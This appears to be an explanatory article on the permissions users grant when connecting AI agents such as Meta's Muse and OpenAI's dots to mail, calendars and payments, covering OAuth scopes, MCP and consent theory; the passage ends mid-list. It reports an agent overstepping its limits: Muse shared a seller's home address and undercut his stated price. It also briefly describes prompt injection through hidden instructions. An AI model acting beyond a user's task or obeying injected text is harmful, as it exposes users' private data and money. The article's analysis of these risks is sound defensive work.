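# What users authorize when they connect an AI agent to outside services

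## What happens when someone connects an agent to an outside service?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools and services, with little or no step-by-step direction from its user. While a chatbot stops after answering a message, an agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop: the model picks a step, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that this loop lets an agent keep acting while its user is looking elsewhere. Much of what people want done involves accounts at other companies, such as a mailbox or a calendar, so the user has to give the agent access to them. This link is called a connection, and people usually make one by clicking "Allow" on a screen. What they authorize by clicking is partly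 a technical question and partly a moral and legal one.

Two products brought such agents to a mass public in September 2026. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI followed later that month with dots, "always on" agents that work inside ChatGPT and in workplace programs such as Slack. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Far fewer people use Muse regularly than have set it up. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from some weeks after the launch, reported that just over 3 million people prompt it at least once a week. Someone who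 links an inbox and then stops using the agent has still given it access.

Dots were first available on ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. They are on by default for large companies using ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who don't have a dot.

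*OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Dot and Muse can both access emails, logins and calendar events. Muse also connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Zuckerberg said Plaid had never seen such activity with its connector on any other service, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). Dots can sign in to websites with passwords the user keeps in ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

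### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own only produces text. As *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes it, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar and sending the email. With tools, software can do this work instead. A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. To use one, the model writes out the name and the inputs, and the software around the model makes the call. For example, a weather tool takes a city and returns a temperature, and an email tool takes a recipient and a message and sends the email.

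The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common format for offering and calling tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. An MCP server provides access to the outside service, and an MCP client runs inside the agent product. The client asks the server which tools it has, shows their descriptions to the model, relays the model's calls and returns the results. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, found that MCP was ahead of its rivals in adoption. By July 2026, the project's main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its latest release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Those downloads are made by developers and their build systems, so the figure is a better guide to how many products use MCP than to how many people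 do.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. When a user asks for a dentist appointment, for example, the model may work out that it needs to search their calendar. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications ask for confirmation, but developers can choose whether and how to follow these recommendations in each product.

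The list of tools can also change. A server may add tools months after the user connected it, and the agent can then do things through the old connection that the user could not have foreseen when approving it. The server can limit this by listing only the tools that the user's existing grant covers.

Results come back to the model as text or data, and text that an agent reads can mislead it.

### One connection, step by step

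Suppose a user named Ana connects her mail, calendar and payment card to an agent. She then asks it to find a dentist who is free next week, book a visit and pay a deposit of up to $40.

Her mail connection will most likely use OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with sharing passwords. The program had to store the password, and it got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could not revoke one program's access without changing the password, which cut off all the other programs too. OAuth instead gives each program its own credential.

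The standard names four parties. The resource owner is Ana. The client is the agent product. The resource server holds her mail, and the authorization server, which usually belongs to the same mail company, handles sign-in and permission. A typical connection then goes like this:

1. Ana chooses to connect her mail. The agent product opens her browser at the authorization server and passes along the scopes it wants. A scope is a label that names a kind of access.
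2. Ana signs in with the mail company. The agent product never sees her password.
3. The mail company shows a consent screen, which names the product and lists the access it has requested. Ana clicks "Allow".
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent product with a one-time code.
5. The product trades the code for an access token and, in many cases, a refresh token as well.
6. Each time the agent uses a mail tool, the product attaches the access token to the request. The resource server checks the token and, if it is valid for that request, does what the request asks.
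7. When the access token expires, the product sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token. Ana has no part in this, and may be asleep.

The scopes in step 1 can be broad. xAI lists the Gmail scopes that its assistant Grok requests: `gmail.readonly` to search and read mail, `gmail.modify` for drafts, trash and labels, and `gmail.send` to send, reply and forward. Grok requests the last two only when an organization's administrators turn on the matching tools.

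Hardt defines the access token as a string that stands for "a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". Nothing in the token refers to the dentist or to next week. When a request arrives with a valid token, the mail company can't tell from the token whether the message is the one Ana wanted.

This worried people less with older programs, perhaps because each program had a familiar purpose. In Hardt's example, a user lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. The token doesn't require the service to print anything, but people know what a printing service does with photos. An agent has no such fixed purpose. With one token, it may use the same mailbox to book a dentist appointment one day and argue with a landlord the next.

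South's paper treats an agent as one more OAuth client and calls the ordinary consent flow the main way to give consumer agents authority. But it also notes that after consent, an agent has to work out from loose instructions how much the user has delegated to it, whereas older software acts on clicks and filled-in forms, which leave little doubt about what the user wants.

MCP uses the same flow, with the agent product as the client and the MCP server as the resource server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires each token to work for only one named server, so a token for Ana's calendar doesn't work on the server for her mail. Under the same specification, when the agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client should request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing one. A grant therefore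 tends to grow as the agent takes on new kinds of work. Where the MCP server is separate from the service behind it, the server needs its own credentials for that service, and South's paper found that developers often rely on custom arrangements for this second connection.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. If Ana uses dots, her $40 deposit will go through a security check, but her outgoing mail may not.

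Some access involves no consent screen. If the dentist only takes bookings on a website, the agent may sign in with Ana's stored password and use the site as she would. South's paper warns that agents that work through a browser in this way bypass the controls that OAuth provides. Because the agent is signed in as Ana, it can presumably do whatever she can do there.

### Three layers of permission

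Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out a layer. The keys are the provider grant, meaning the access that the outside service gives the agent once the user approves its consent screen. The to-do list is the instruction for the task. Between them sits the approval setting, the agent product's own rule for when it must ask the user before using access it already has. Ana's mail might look like this:

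| Layer | Where Ana sets it | What holds the agent to it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider grant | The mail company's consent screen | The mail company's servers | Reading all her mail, and sending any message as her |
| Approval setting | The agent product's settings, or a prompt during a task | The agent product | Reading and sending without asking |
| Instruction | Her own words | Mostly the model's reading of those words | Writing to dentists about a visit next week |

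The first two are separate, though they are easy to confuse because both involve a button marked "Allow". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the settings there determine when ChatGPT asks before it reads or acts, from every time to never, but don't give ChatGPT access to an account or take it away. If Ana changes the setting to "Always ask", the access granted by the mail company stays the same. Anthropic also separates Claude's Gmail connection from the rule on whether Claude needs approval for each action. For Muse, a separate system named Sentinel applies the rule. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes how Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Meta says that users can narrow a permission to one task or transaction, which would bring the approval setting much closer to the instruction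 than the table shows.

Each layer can allow more than the one below it. The grant often covers more than any single task needs because the product requests it before a task exists. In company workspaces, for example, ChatGPT requests the Google scopes for all the actions that administrators have enabled, regardless of what an employee later asks it to do. An approval setting can then limit what the agent does without asking, such as by letting it read freely but requiring approval before it sends anything, or it can leave the agent free to use the whole grant.

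Let G be the actions that the provider grant allows, A those that the approval setting allows without a prompt, and T those that the task calls for. An action in both G and A goes ahead. An action in G but outside A leads to a runtime prompt, which is a request for permission mid-task, or in some sensitive cases to a refusal. An action outside G fails even if it is in A, so choosing "Allow all actions" does not let an agent send mail through a read-only grant. Overreach is an action in G but outside T, and Ana gets a chance to stop it only if it is also outside A.

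Suppose the agent finds a dentist and, to be helpful, writes to Ana's manager that she will be out on Thursday afternoon. Ana never requested this message, but the mail company accepts it because the token covers sending, and the agent product lets it through because Ana chose not to be asked for approval.

Something close to this happened to Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto whose case Grantham-Philips reports. Robb had Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse struck a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the man turned up late at night, messaged him, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb later learned that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse access his Marketplace profile, where his pickup address was stored. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer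 or sharing the address, but the approval setting didn't require it to.

The same story describes a different kind of mistake with another item. Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. This time Robb had stated his limit, but it was in an instruction, so it depended on the model following it. One man's experience can't show how common either mistake is, though Robb regularly reviews consumer technology and is unlikely to be among Meta's least prepared users.

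Users and companies can disagree about whether a user granted access at all. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse was monitoring notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a user would have to turn on both an Apple security feature and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither permission.

The layers also end separately. Ana's instruction is finished once the dentist has confirmed and the deposit has gone through, but the approval setting stays where she left it, and the grant lasts until she disconnects the account, the mail company revokes it or the tokens expire. Disconnecting stops future access, but OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that existing chats, saved files and memories remain until the user deletes them separately. If Ana disconnects her mail the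 day after her visit, the agent can no longer open the mailbox, but what it has already copied into her chats is still there.

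## What does an OAuth scope permit, and what can it not express?

The mail company enforces Ana's provider grant by comparing each request with the scopes on the token. If she wants a limit that scopes cannot express, the company cannot enforce it through the grant.

Hardt's OAuth 2.0 standard defines little about scopes beyond their format. A scope value is a list of text strings, in any order, separated by spaces. Each string adds a range of access, and a token allows every call that at least one of its strings allows. Adding a string can widen access but never narrow it, so a developer can't add one that means "except messages from the user's doctor".

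The mail company decides which scope strings exist and what each one covers, and the agent's developer picks which ones to request. The standard lets the server grant only part of the request, on Ana's instructions or under its own policy, provided it reports to the product which scopes it granted. But Ana can choose only among the scopes the mail company has defined.

### Mail and calendar scopes

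Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail, some of which combine permissions that a user might want to grant separately. `gmail.compose` covers both managing drafts and sending mail, and no scope covers drafts alone. A product that only writes drafts for the user to check must therefore request permission to send mail too.

`gmail.modify` is broader still. Google describes it as including reading, composing and sending mail. xAI's Grok requests it for drafts, trash and labels, and requests `gmail.send` separately for sending. A company that turned on Grok's labelling tools but left its sending tools off would apparently still have issued a token that can send mail, and only the choice of tools in Grok would prevent sending.

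Microsoft uses similar labels, which Nylas' *oauth scopes for email explained* matches with Google's. If the dentists take bookings by email, Ana's request needs roughly this access:

| Step | Google scope | Microsoft permission | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| See when Ana is free and add the visit | `calendar` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | Which days, and whether the agent may change her other appointments |
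| Write to dentists | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` | Who gets a message, how many go out and what they contain |
| Read the replies | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` | Which messages, and from how long ago |

None of these covers the deposit, which depends on whatever wallet or card system the agent product uses.

An OAuth scope for reading mail doesn't record a purpose, so an agent that searches a user's mail for her dentist's address can then use what it finds to suggest birthday presents without exceeding the scope.

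Scopes don't limit how often an agent can use its access either. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the group that maintains OAuth, describes a user whose research agent downloads hundreds of papers through his subscription. The database company mistakes the traffic for an attack and locks his account. He might have been happy with a limit of 100 papers an hour, but a standard scope is either granted or withheld and can't set such a limit.

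A scope also has no end date, and the agent product can usually renew the token that carries it.

A provider can build more into a scope than an action and a service. A few Google scopes also include a condition, such as one that lets a Gmail add-on view messages only while the add-on is running. That condition suits software that works alongside its user, but it is less useful for an agent whose main appeal is that it keeps working after the user leaves.

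Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity, and requires more review of developers who request the more sensitive ones. `gmail.metadata`, which covers labels and headers but not the text of messages, is in the strictest class, one above `gmail.send`. This ranking fits the danger Google uses to define the classes, which is a program collecting personal data. But an agent can also do harm by acting. For example, a message sent in Ana's name to her manager could easily harm her more than a program reading her subject lines.

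As part of the review, Google asks developers to justify the scopes they request. The sample answer in Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* justifies the full `calendar` scope for an app that shows the user's calendar on a scheduling screen and syncs changes back. Requiring a justification is a reasonable test for a scheduling app but a weak one for a general agent, because the agent's developer can truthfully justify almost any scope by pointing to some user who will need it.

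### A kind of call and a particular call

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem in terms from programming. An operator is the action a tool performs, such as a transfer, and the operands are its details, such as the amount and the recipient. Together they form an operation. If a user tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It doesn't know which amount or recipient the user intended, or that the user wanted only one transfer.

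A call has the form o(x₁, …, xₖ), where o is the operator and the x's are its operands. A scope that covers o permits the call with any operand values the account allows. The task requires only a few of those values, and often exactly one.

Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the right operator but changed the amount or sent the money to someone else. Scope-based authorization allowed all of them. This result was almost inevitable given how scopes work, so the test illustrates the gap but doesn't measure how often real agents make such calls.

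One difficulty with making scopes narrower, for example by defining `transfer_up_to_500`, is the number of scopes required. A payment company that wanted to distinguish 10 ranges of amount, 50 kinds of payee and 4 time periods would need 10 × 50 × 4 = 2,000 scopes for payments alone. In general, dividing each of k operands into n₁, …, nₖ classes gives n₁ × … × nₖ scopes for one operator. Chen and colleagues call this "scope explosion" and give the example of a home with hundreds of connected devices, whose owner would face a list of thousands of permissions.

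Ranges also allow payments of amounts that nobody chose. As Sharma and colleagues point out, an agent told to pay $100 may not pay $499 just because its limit is $500. A cap is useful as a general safety rule, but it is less specific than the user's decision about this payment.

The hardest problem is that some details don't exist yet when the user grants access. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an instruction to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, where the amount depends on what another bank reports at the time. Ana's request sounds simpler but has the same problem, because she doesn't know which dentist will have a free slot or what deposit they will want. A scope for payments up to $40 would allow a $25 deposit to the right dentist, but it would also allow a $40 payment to a stranger and, unless the payment company kept a running total, another $40 the next day.

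Narrower scopes are still worth having. If Ana's agent holds `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` in place of `gmail.modify`, it can do everything her task needs and can't put her mail in the trash. In the previous section's notation, that makes G smaller. It can't make G equal to T, because T depends on details that only come up during the task. (An extension to OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a request include such details.)

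It isn't always clear which scope is the narrowest. Google publishes a list of the scopes that authorize each method in 517 of its programming interfaces, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Any one of a method's scopes is enough to call it, and the developer chooses which to request. For sending a message, `gmail.send` is the least powerful choice, though `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify` would also work. But if a product needs to read Ana's drafts, `gmail.readonly` would also let it read the rest of her mail, and `gmail.compose` would also let it send messages. Neither scope contains the other, so a rule to request the least access doesn't determine which one to request.

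*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that a token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, while an agent may devise actions that nobody listed in advance. In one of the paper's examples, an employee wants an agent to read her mail only while the agent is operating inside the company network. Whether that condition holds can change from one request to the next, but the token's list of scope strings is fixed, so another part of the system has to check the condition.

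### How access builds up

In practice, grants tend to grow beyond the one-time, single-task grant in Ana's example. One cause is bundling, where a developer requests scopes early to avoid interrupting the user later. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists this as a common mistake, along with catch-all scopes such as `full-access`.

Bundling can also happen unintentionally. Under the current Model Context Protocol authorization specification, an agent product connecting to an MCP server should request the scopes specified in the server's first refusal. If the refusal specifies none, the product requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but another common mistake is to publish every possible scope. If a server's developer does this, users may be asked to grant access to everything the server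 offers the first time they connect.

Developers have little reason to remove scopes their servers no longer need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features and keep those scopes after the features are gone. It also describes an email-summarizing tool that can delete and send messages. The catalogue doesn't estimate how common either problem is.

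Access can also outlast the task the user granted it for. An agent can use a refresh token to get new access tokens, but only with the same scopes or fewer, so refreshing extends a grant without broadening it. Under the MCP specification, an agent product that wants refresh tokens may add a scope called `offline_access` to its request, if the authorization server supports it. This scope adds access while the user is away, and its name doesn't mention mail, calendars or payments. Ana has a good reason to want this access, since a dentist may reply in the evening and the slot may be gone by morning. But it also leaves the agent able to read her mail in the spring, when she has forgotten about the dentist.

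Even a few hours between granting a permission and using it can matter. WorkOS's *MCP* describes a hypothetical agent that tries to delete a company's live database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the request goes ahead. WorkOS, which sells identity software, points out that MCP has no standard way for a server to require a person to confirm they are still present before it proceeds.

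Then there are step-up requests, in which, as the previous section mentioned, the product asks for its old scopes and the missing one together. If Sₙ is the set of scopes requested so far and C is the set that the server now requires, the next request is for

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ C.

Without this rule, a client can get stuck in an infinite loop. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how the company's engineers ran into one with a client that didn't accumulate scopes. Suppose such a client has a token for reading files and needs to write a file. It swaps its token for one that only allows writing, fails at its next attempt to read, swaps back, and so on. Adding scopes together fixes the loop, but the set then only grows, and the step-up procedure has no step for giving a scope back when the task is done. If Ana's agent gains permission to read mail in January, to send it in March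 and to change her filters in June, it still has all three permissions in July when she asks about a dentist's opening hours.

### Access combined across services

An agent can also combine permissions from different services. Suppose Ana has let her agent read her mail and write to her calendar, which her colleagues can see. The agent reads a message from a clinic and, trying to be useful, adds a calendar entry called "Follow-up on biopsy result". It has used both permissions as their labels describe, but it has made private medical information visible to her colleagues. Neither consent screen mentioned that this could happen.

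The number of such routes grows faster than the number of consent screens. An agent that can read from and write to n services can move information from one service to another along n(n − 1) routes, so five connections give 20 routes and ten give 90. Not all of these routes are harmful, and many are the reason people connect an agent. Booking a dentist appointment, for example, means copying information from the calendar into an email. But the user approves each service separately and never sees the routes.

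MCP's rule that a token works for only one server stops the calendar company from using Ana's mail token, but it doesn't stop the agent from copying her message. The agent has already read the message and can write the contents wherever it has permission to write, without passing on the token. Each company sees only its own half of this, since the mail company's records show a program reading a message and the calendar company's show a new entry.

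An attacker can exploit the same combination. *MCP-38* warns that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its loaded tools. One way to do this is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. The agent could then read mail through a connection that seemed safe because it was read-only, and send the contents out through any other connection that allows sending.

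### How often do programs ask for too much?

Several recent studies measured over-broad requests, though mostly in ordinary apps. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace by connecting them to test accounts, using their main features and recording the data they fetched. Canvas, which schools use for coursework, requested full access to Google Drive but only read files to let students choose one to hand in. The researchers partly blame Google, whose scopes are too coarse for some apps to request only the data they use.

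*Lost in Permissions* (2026) examined 1,069 apps for Microsoft 365 and found that together they requested more than 300 different permissions. Several apps asked for more than 20. A long list doesn't prove that an app asks for too much, and the researchers suspect that some of the variation comes from differences in what the apps do. Dimova and colleagues did find that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes, according to *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025).

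*Security study based on the Chatgptplugin system* (2025) comes closer to agents. It sorted the scopes that ChatGPT plugins requested into types, such as global access and identity information, to judge how serious a leak would be, not whether the plugins needed the access. None of these studies measured a consumer agent such as Muse.

Excess access is harder to measure for an agent than for an ordinary app. The app has a fixed set of features, so a researcher can try them all and see which permissions go unused. With an agent, whether a scope is excessive depends on the task. Ana's agent needs `gmail.send` to email a dentist but not to summarize her mail. A useful study would have to sample the tasks people actually give agents and compare the access each task used with the access the agent held at the time.

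Some agent tools don't use OAuth scopes at all. MCP makes authorization optional, and Hyrax (2026) cites a survey by Astrix Security that found OAuth on only 8.5% of MCP servers. The survey counted every server equally, regardless of how many people used it. Since the large mail and calendar companies rely on OAuth, a typical user's connections probably use it more often than 8.5% of the time.

### What can be fixed within the scope model

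Incremental authorization means asking for few permissions at first and for more when a task requires them. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends starting with low-risk read access and naming only the missing scopes when the agent first attempts something more powerful. This addresses bundling, because if Ana never asks the agent to send mail, it never gets permission to.

Asking later should also make a request easier to understand when the user can see what prompted it, but with an agent, the user may not see this. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. On Tuesday afternoon, she gets a request for `parks.book` and `calendar.write` that doesn't mention the picnic. She may not remember why an app would want to book a park, and the request looks much like a phishing attempt. She would like to ask which park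 it chose and whether there is a fee, but the screen only lets her grant or deny the request.

Separate checkboxes let a user accept part of a request. Hardt's standard allows this, since a server may grant fewer scopes than the product requested. Ana could then allow reading and refuse sending. But checkboxes can't divide a scope that the provider has defined as a unit. Ana couldn't accept only the drafting part of `gmail.compose`, for example, because that scope also covers sending.

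Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token and can close connections that people have forgotten about. Hardt's example access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. That is far longer than the agent needs to send one message, but it may be much too short to wait for the reply. Refresh tokens let the agent renew its access while it waits, but they remove much of the protection that expiry provides. A server can refuse to issue them, but then the agent has to stop and ask Ana to authorize it again whenever its access runs out. A provider could compromise by, for example, ending access after a month without use, but any such period is a guess about how long tasks take.

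Ana can revoke one product's access, but Chen and colleagues note that OAuth's standard method revokes a token, while a user may want to cancel only one task. If the agent is also handling Ana's dispute with her landlord, revoking its access to her mail to stop the dentist search will stop the landlord correspondence too. She'll be more reluctant to revoke a broad token as the agent uses it for more tasks.

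### The case for OAuth

OAuth replaced shared passwords with access that Ana can revoke for one product at a time, and much of this criticism takes that improvement for granted. People can ask for a permission that names the dentist only because OAuth made it normal to give a program access to less than the whole account.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that agents don't need a fundamentally new system. Companies have run background programs with long-lived access for many years, and refresh tokens and step-up requests were familiar before agents used them. Tabata thinks the work now is to apply established practice consistently. This argument is persuasive for a company whose administrators choose and monitor the connections. South's paper likewise found that OAuth works well when an agent stays within one organization's systems and the user is present. Tabata's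 argument is less reassuring for Ana, who has no administrator and whose agent works across several companies while she does something else.

OAuth's main strength is that the provider enforces the limit. An agent with only `gmail.readonly` can't send mail from Ana's account, even if the model misunderstands her or follows instructions from a malicious web page. An instruction or an approval setting doesn't give that assurance. Not all critics think OAuth should interpret what users want. Chen and colleagues assign that job to the agent, and ask for standard ways to send the context and limits of a task along with the permission. On this view, scopes are a sound outer limit but shouldn't be treated as a record of what the user asked for.

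OAuth also allows better records because each product has its own credentials. A service can in principle log which product made a request, which it couldn't do if they all signed in with Ana's password. In practice, according to South's paper, services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. A token can identify both the person and the agent acting for them, but only if the companies on both sides support this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

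Better logs would still not settle a dispute over the message to Ana's manager, because they could prove that her agent sent it but not that she had asked for it.

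## When is clicking "Allow" consent, and to what exactly?

Ana didn't ask her agent to write to her manager, but people often permit things they haven't asked for. The company behind the agent could argue that she permitted the message when she clicked "Allow". That argument holds only if her click was consent and the consent covered the message. Most of the relevant theory comes from medicine, where doctors have long had to get consent from patients who, like Ana, understand only part of what they are agreeing to.

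### Authorization and effective consent

Writers on medical ethics usually divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) reject a definition that requires all five, because a doctor who needs an operation can give well-informed consent without anyone disclosing anything to her. They attribute the prominence of disclosure to medical convention and malpractice law.

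They argue that the term has two meanings. One is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. The other is effective consent, meaning any consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, 19-year-old Carol decides to give a kidney to her injured twin after years of expecting to be asked, but her state doesn't let anyone under 21 consent to surgery. Her authorization is autonomous but not effective. Consent could be effective but not autonomous under a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not.

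Ana's click on the mail company's screen is effective consent, at least under OAuth's rules, though the law has its own tests. The authorization server issues the token whether or not she has read the screen. It is harder to tell whether she has autonomously authorized anything.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorizing from merely assenting. A patient who submits to a doctor's orders assents without using his own authority to give permission. To authorize, he must understand that he is taking on responsibility for what he permits and giving someone else the authority to do it. A person who clicks "Allow" to get rid of a window blocking her calendar may understand neither. In a survey they cite, 21% of Americans had no understanding of the term "informed consent", and one of the most common answers was that it meant letting the doctor do whatever he saw fit.

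Letting someone else decide can still be consent. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make every decision about treatment, and that people can give broad authorization within general guidelines or narrow authorization for one procedure. Someone who gives an agent access to her whole mailbox, knowing that it will act in ways she can't predict, may therefore have authorized those actions. The difficulty in Ana's case is that she thought she was authorizing something narrow.

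According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person needs to know only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Ana easily meets the first two requirements. But the third requires her and the recipient to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change, and they don't share one if the company thinks she has opened all her outgoing mail to the agent while she thinks she has let it write only to dentists.

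Voluntariness is less of a problem for Ana, who could phone the dentists herself, than for an employee whose company has turned on an agent and expects her to use it. Competence depends on the task. Manson (2018), in *The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a person with dementia who can decide whether a neighbour may come in but not whether to make a large financial decision. Similarly, he might be competent to let an agent read out his appointments but not to let it spend his savings. An ordinary sign-in shows at most that he has the password, not that he is competent to authorize either task.

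Faden and Beauchamp analyze consent only in medicine and research, though they grant that someone could stretch the concept to everyday authorizations such as appliance repairs or "hiring an agent", by which they meant a human one. Their test for consent rules is useful here too. All else equal, a set of rules is better if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that aren't autonomous. A one-click screen rejects almost no one who means to consent, but it also accepts nearly everyone who doesn't know what the click covers.

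### Consent as a waiver

In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) argues that the point of consent procedures is to give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person consenting. She is not persuaded by the many writers who say consent matters because it respects autonomy, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as bold and reflective ones.

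Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as a waiver. Some norms apply by default, such as the norm against cutting someone open. A patient who consents to an operation waives that norm for one surgical team and one procedure, and leaves it in force for everyone else. On this account, consent makes sense only where a norm already forbids something. In a later chapter, Manson adds that the patient keeps her right but makes a limited exception to it.

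Without Ana's permission, the agent's company may not read her letters, write in her name or spend her money. Approving `gmail.readonly` waives the norm against reading her mail, but not the norm against repeating what it contains. Her permission to send may waive the norm against writing in her name, at least to dentists, but she could reasonably say that she never waived the norm against telling her employer about her private appointments. To justify a message sent in her name, the company would therefore have to show that clicking "Allow" waived each norm that the message would otherwise have broken.

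### Why consent to one description may not cover another

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that a person consents to an act "under a certain description". O'Neill explains that consent, like belief or hope, is a propositional attitude, so its object is a proposition describing the act. Such attitudes don't automatically carry over from one description to another. A woman can believe that her dentist is kind without believing that the owner of the blue car outside is kind, even if the dentist owns the car.

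A person who consents to something hasn't necessarily consented to everything it entails or causes. O'Neill's example is the scandal at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents had consented to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies, and objected when they learned that the hospital had removed organs. Although organs consist of tissue, O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic.

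An earlier paper, O'Neill's *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), concludes that people consent to "rather little", so appeals to consent can't justify much. This seems too strong if it means that consent never covers features of an act that the person didn't know about. Manson gives the example of a patient who lets a clinician take blood, not knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. She can't have intended to permit the use of a Scottish syringe. But if that put the act outside her consent, nobody could ever permit anything, because every act has endless features that nobody has thought about.

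Manson solves this by separating agreeing from permitting. The patient permitted the use of a Scottish syringe without agreeing to it. She needs to understand that someone will puncture her skin, because that is the description under which the act would wrong her if she hadn't consented. Using a syringe from Scotland breaches no norm, so she doesn't need to know its origin.

The same filter applies to the message to Ana's manager. It may have passed through a server in Ireland, and it doesn't matter that she didn't know. But the message also disclosed to her employer where she would be on Thursday, which people normally get to decide for themselves. An OAuth scope can't capture this difference, because most of what could wrong Ana is in the details of the call.

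Consent doesn't necessarily require a user to approve every detail. A description can always be made more detailed, and O'Neill warns that asking people to agree to long lists of specific propositions turns consent into box-ticking, which may protect an institution from lawsuits without making the consent more genuine.

### Three theories applied to one click

"Scope of consent" here means the range of actions a person permits by consenting, which need not correspond to the scopes on a token. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) asks what determines that range. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out the three answers Dougherty compares.

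On the mental account, consent covers whatever the person intends to permit. The argument for this view is that consent lets people control their own moral boundaries, and they have the most control if their intention alone determines what they consent to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend the related claim that consent is an attitude a person can have without expressing it.

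On the successful communication account, an act is within the scope of a person's consent only if she intends to permit it and the recipient correctly understands that she does. Its defenders also appeal to control, but over other people's behavior. They argue that she doesn't really control what someone does if he isn't acting on her consent.

Dougherty rejects both accounts because they require the person consenting to have intended to permit the act. Woodard illustrates the objection with a host who tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!" while imagining a golden retriever, when the guest's dog is a Labrador. The host has still permitted the Labrador, even if she privately meant to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of her words outweighs her intention.

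Dougherty's own account turns on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes its central principle, which has three conditions. An action A is within the scope of the consent that X gives to Y if and only if:

1. X has given consent and hasn't revoked it.
2. The reliable evidence available sufficiently supports interpreting X as intending the consent to apply to Y's doing A.
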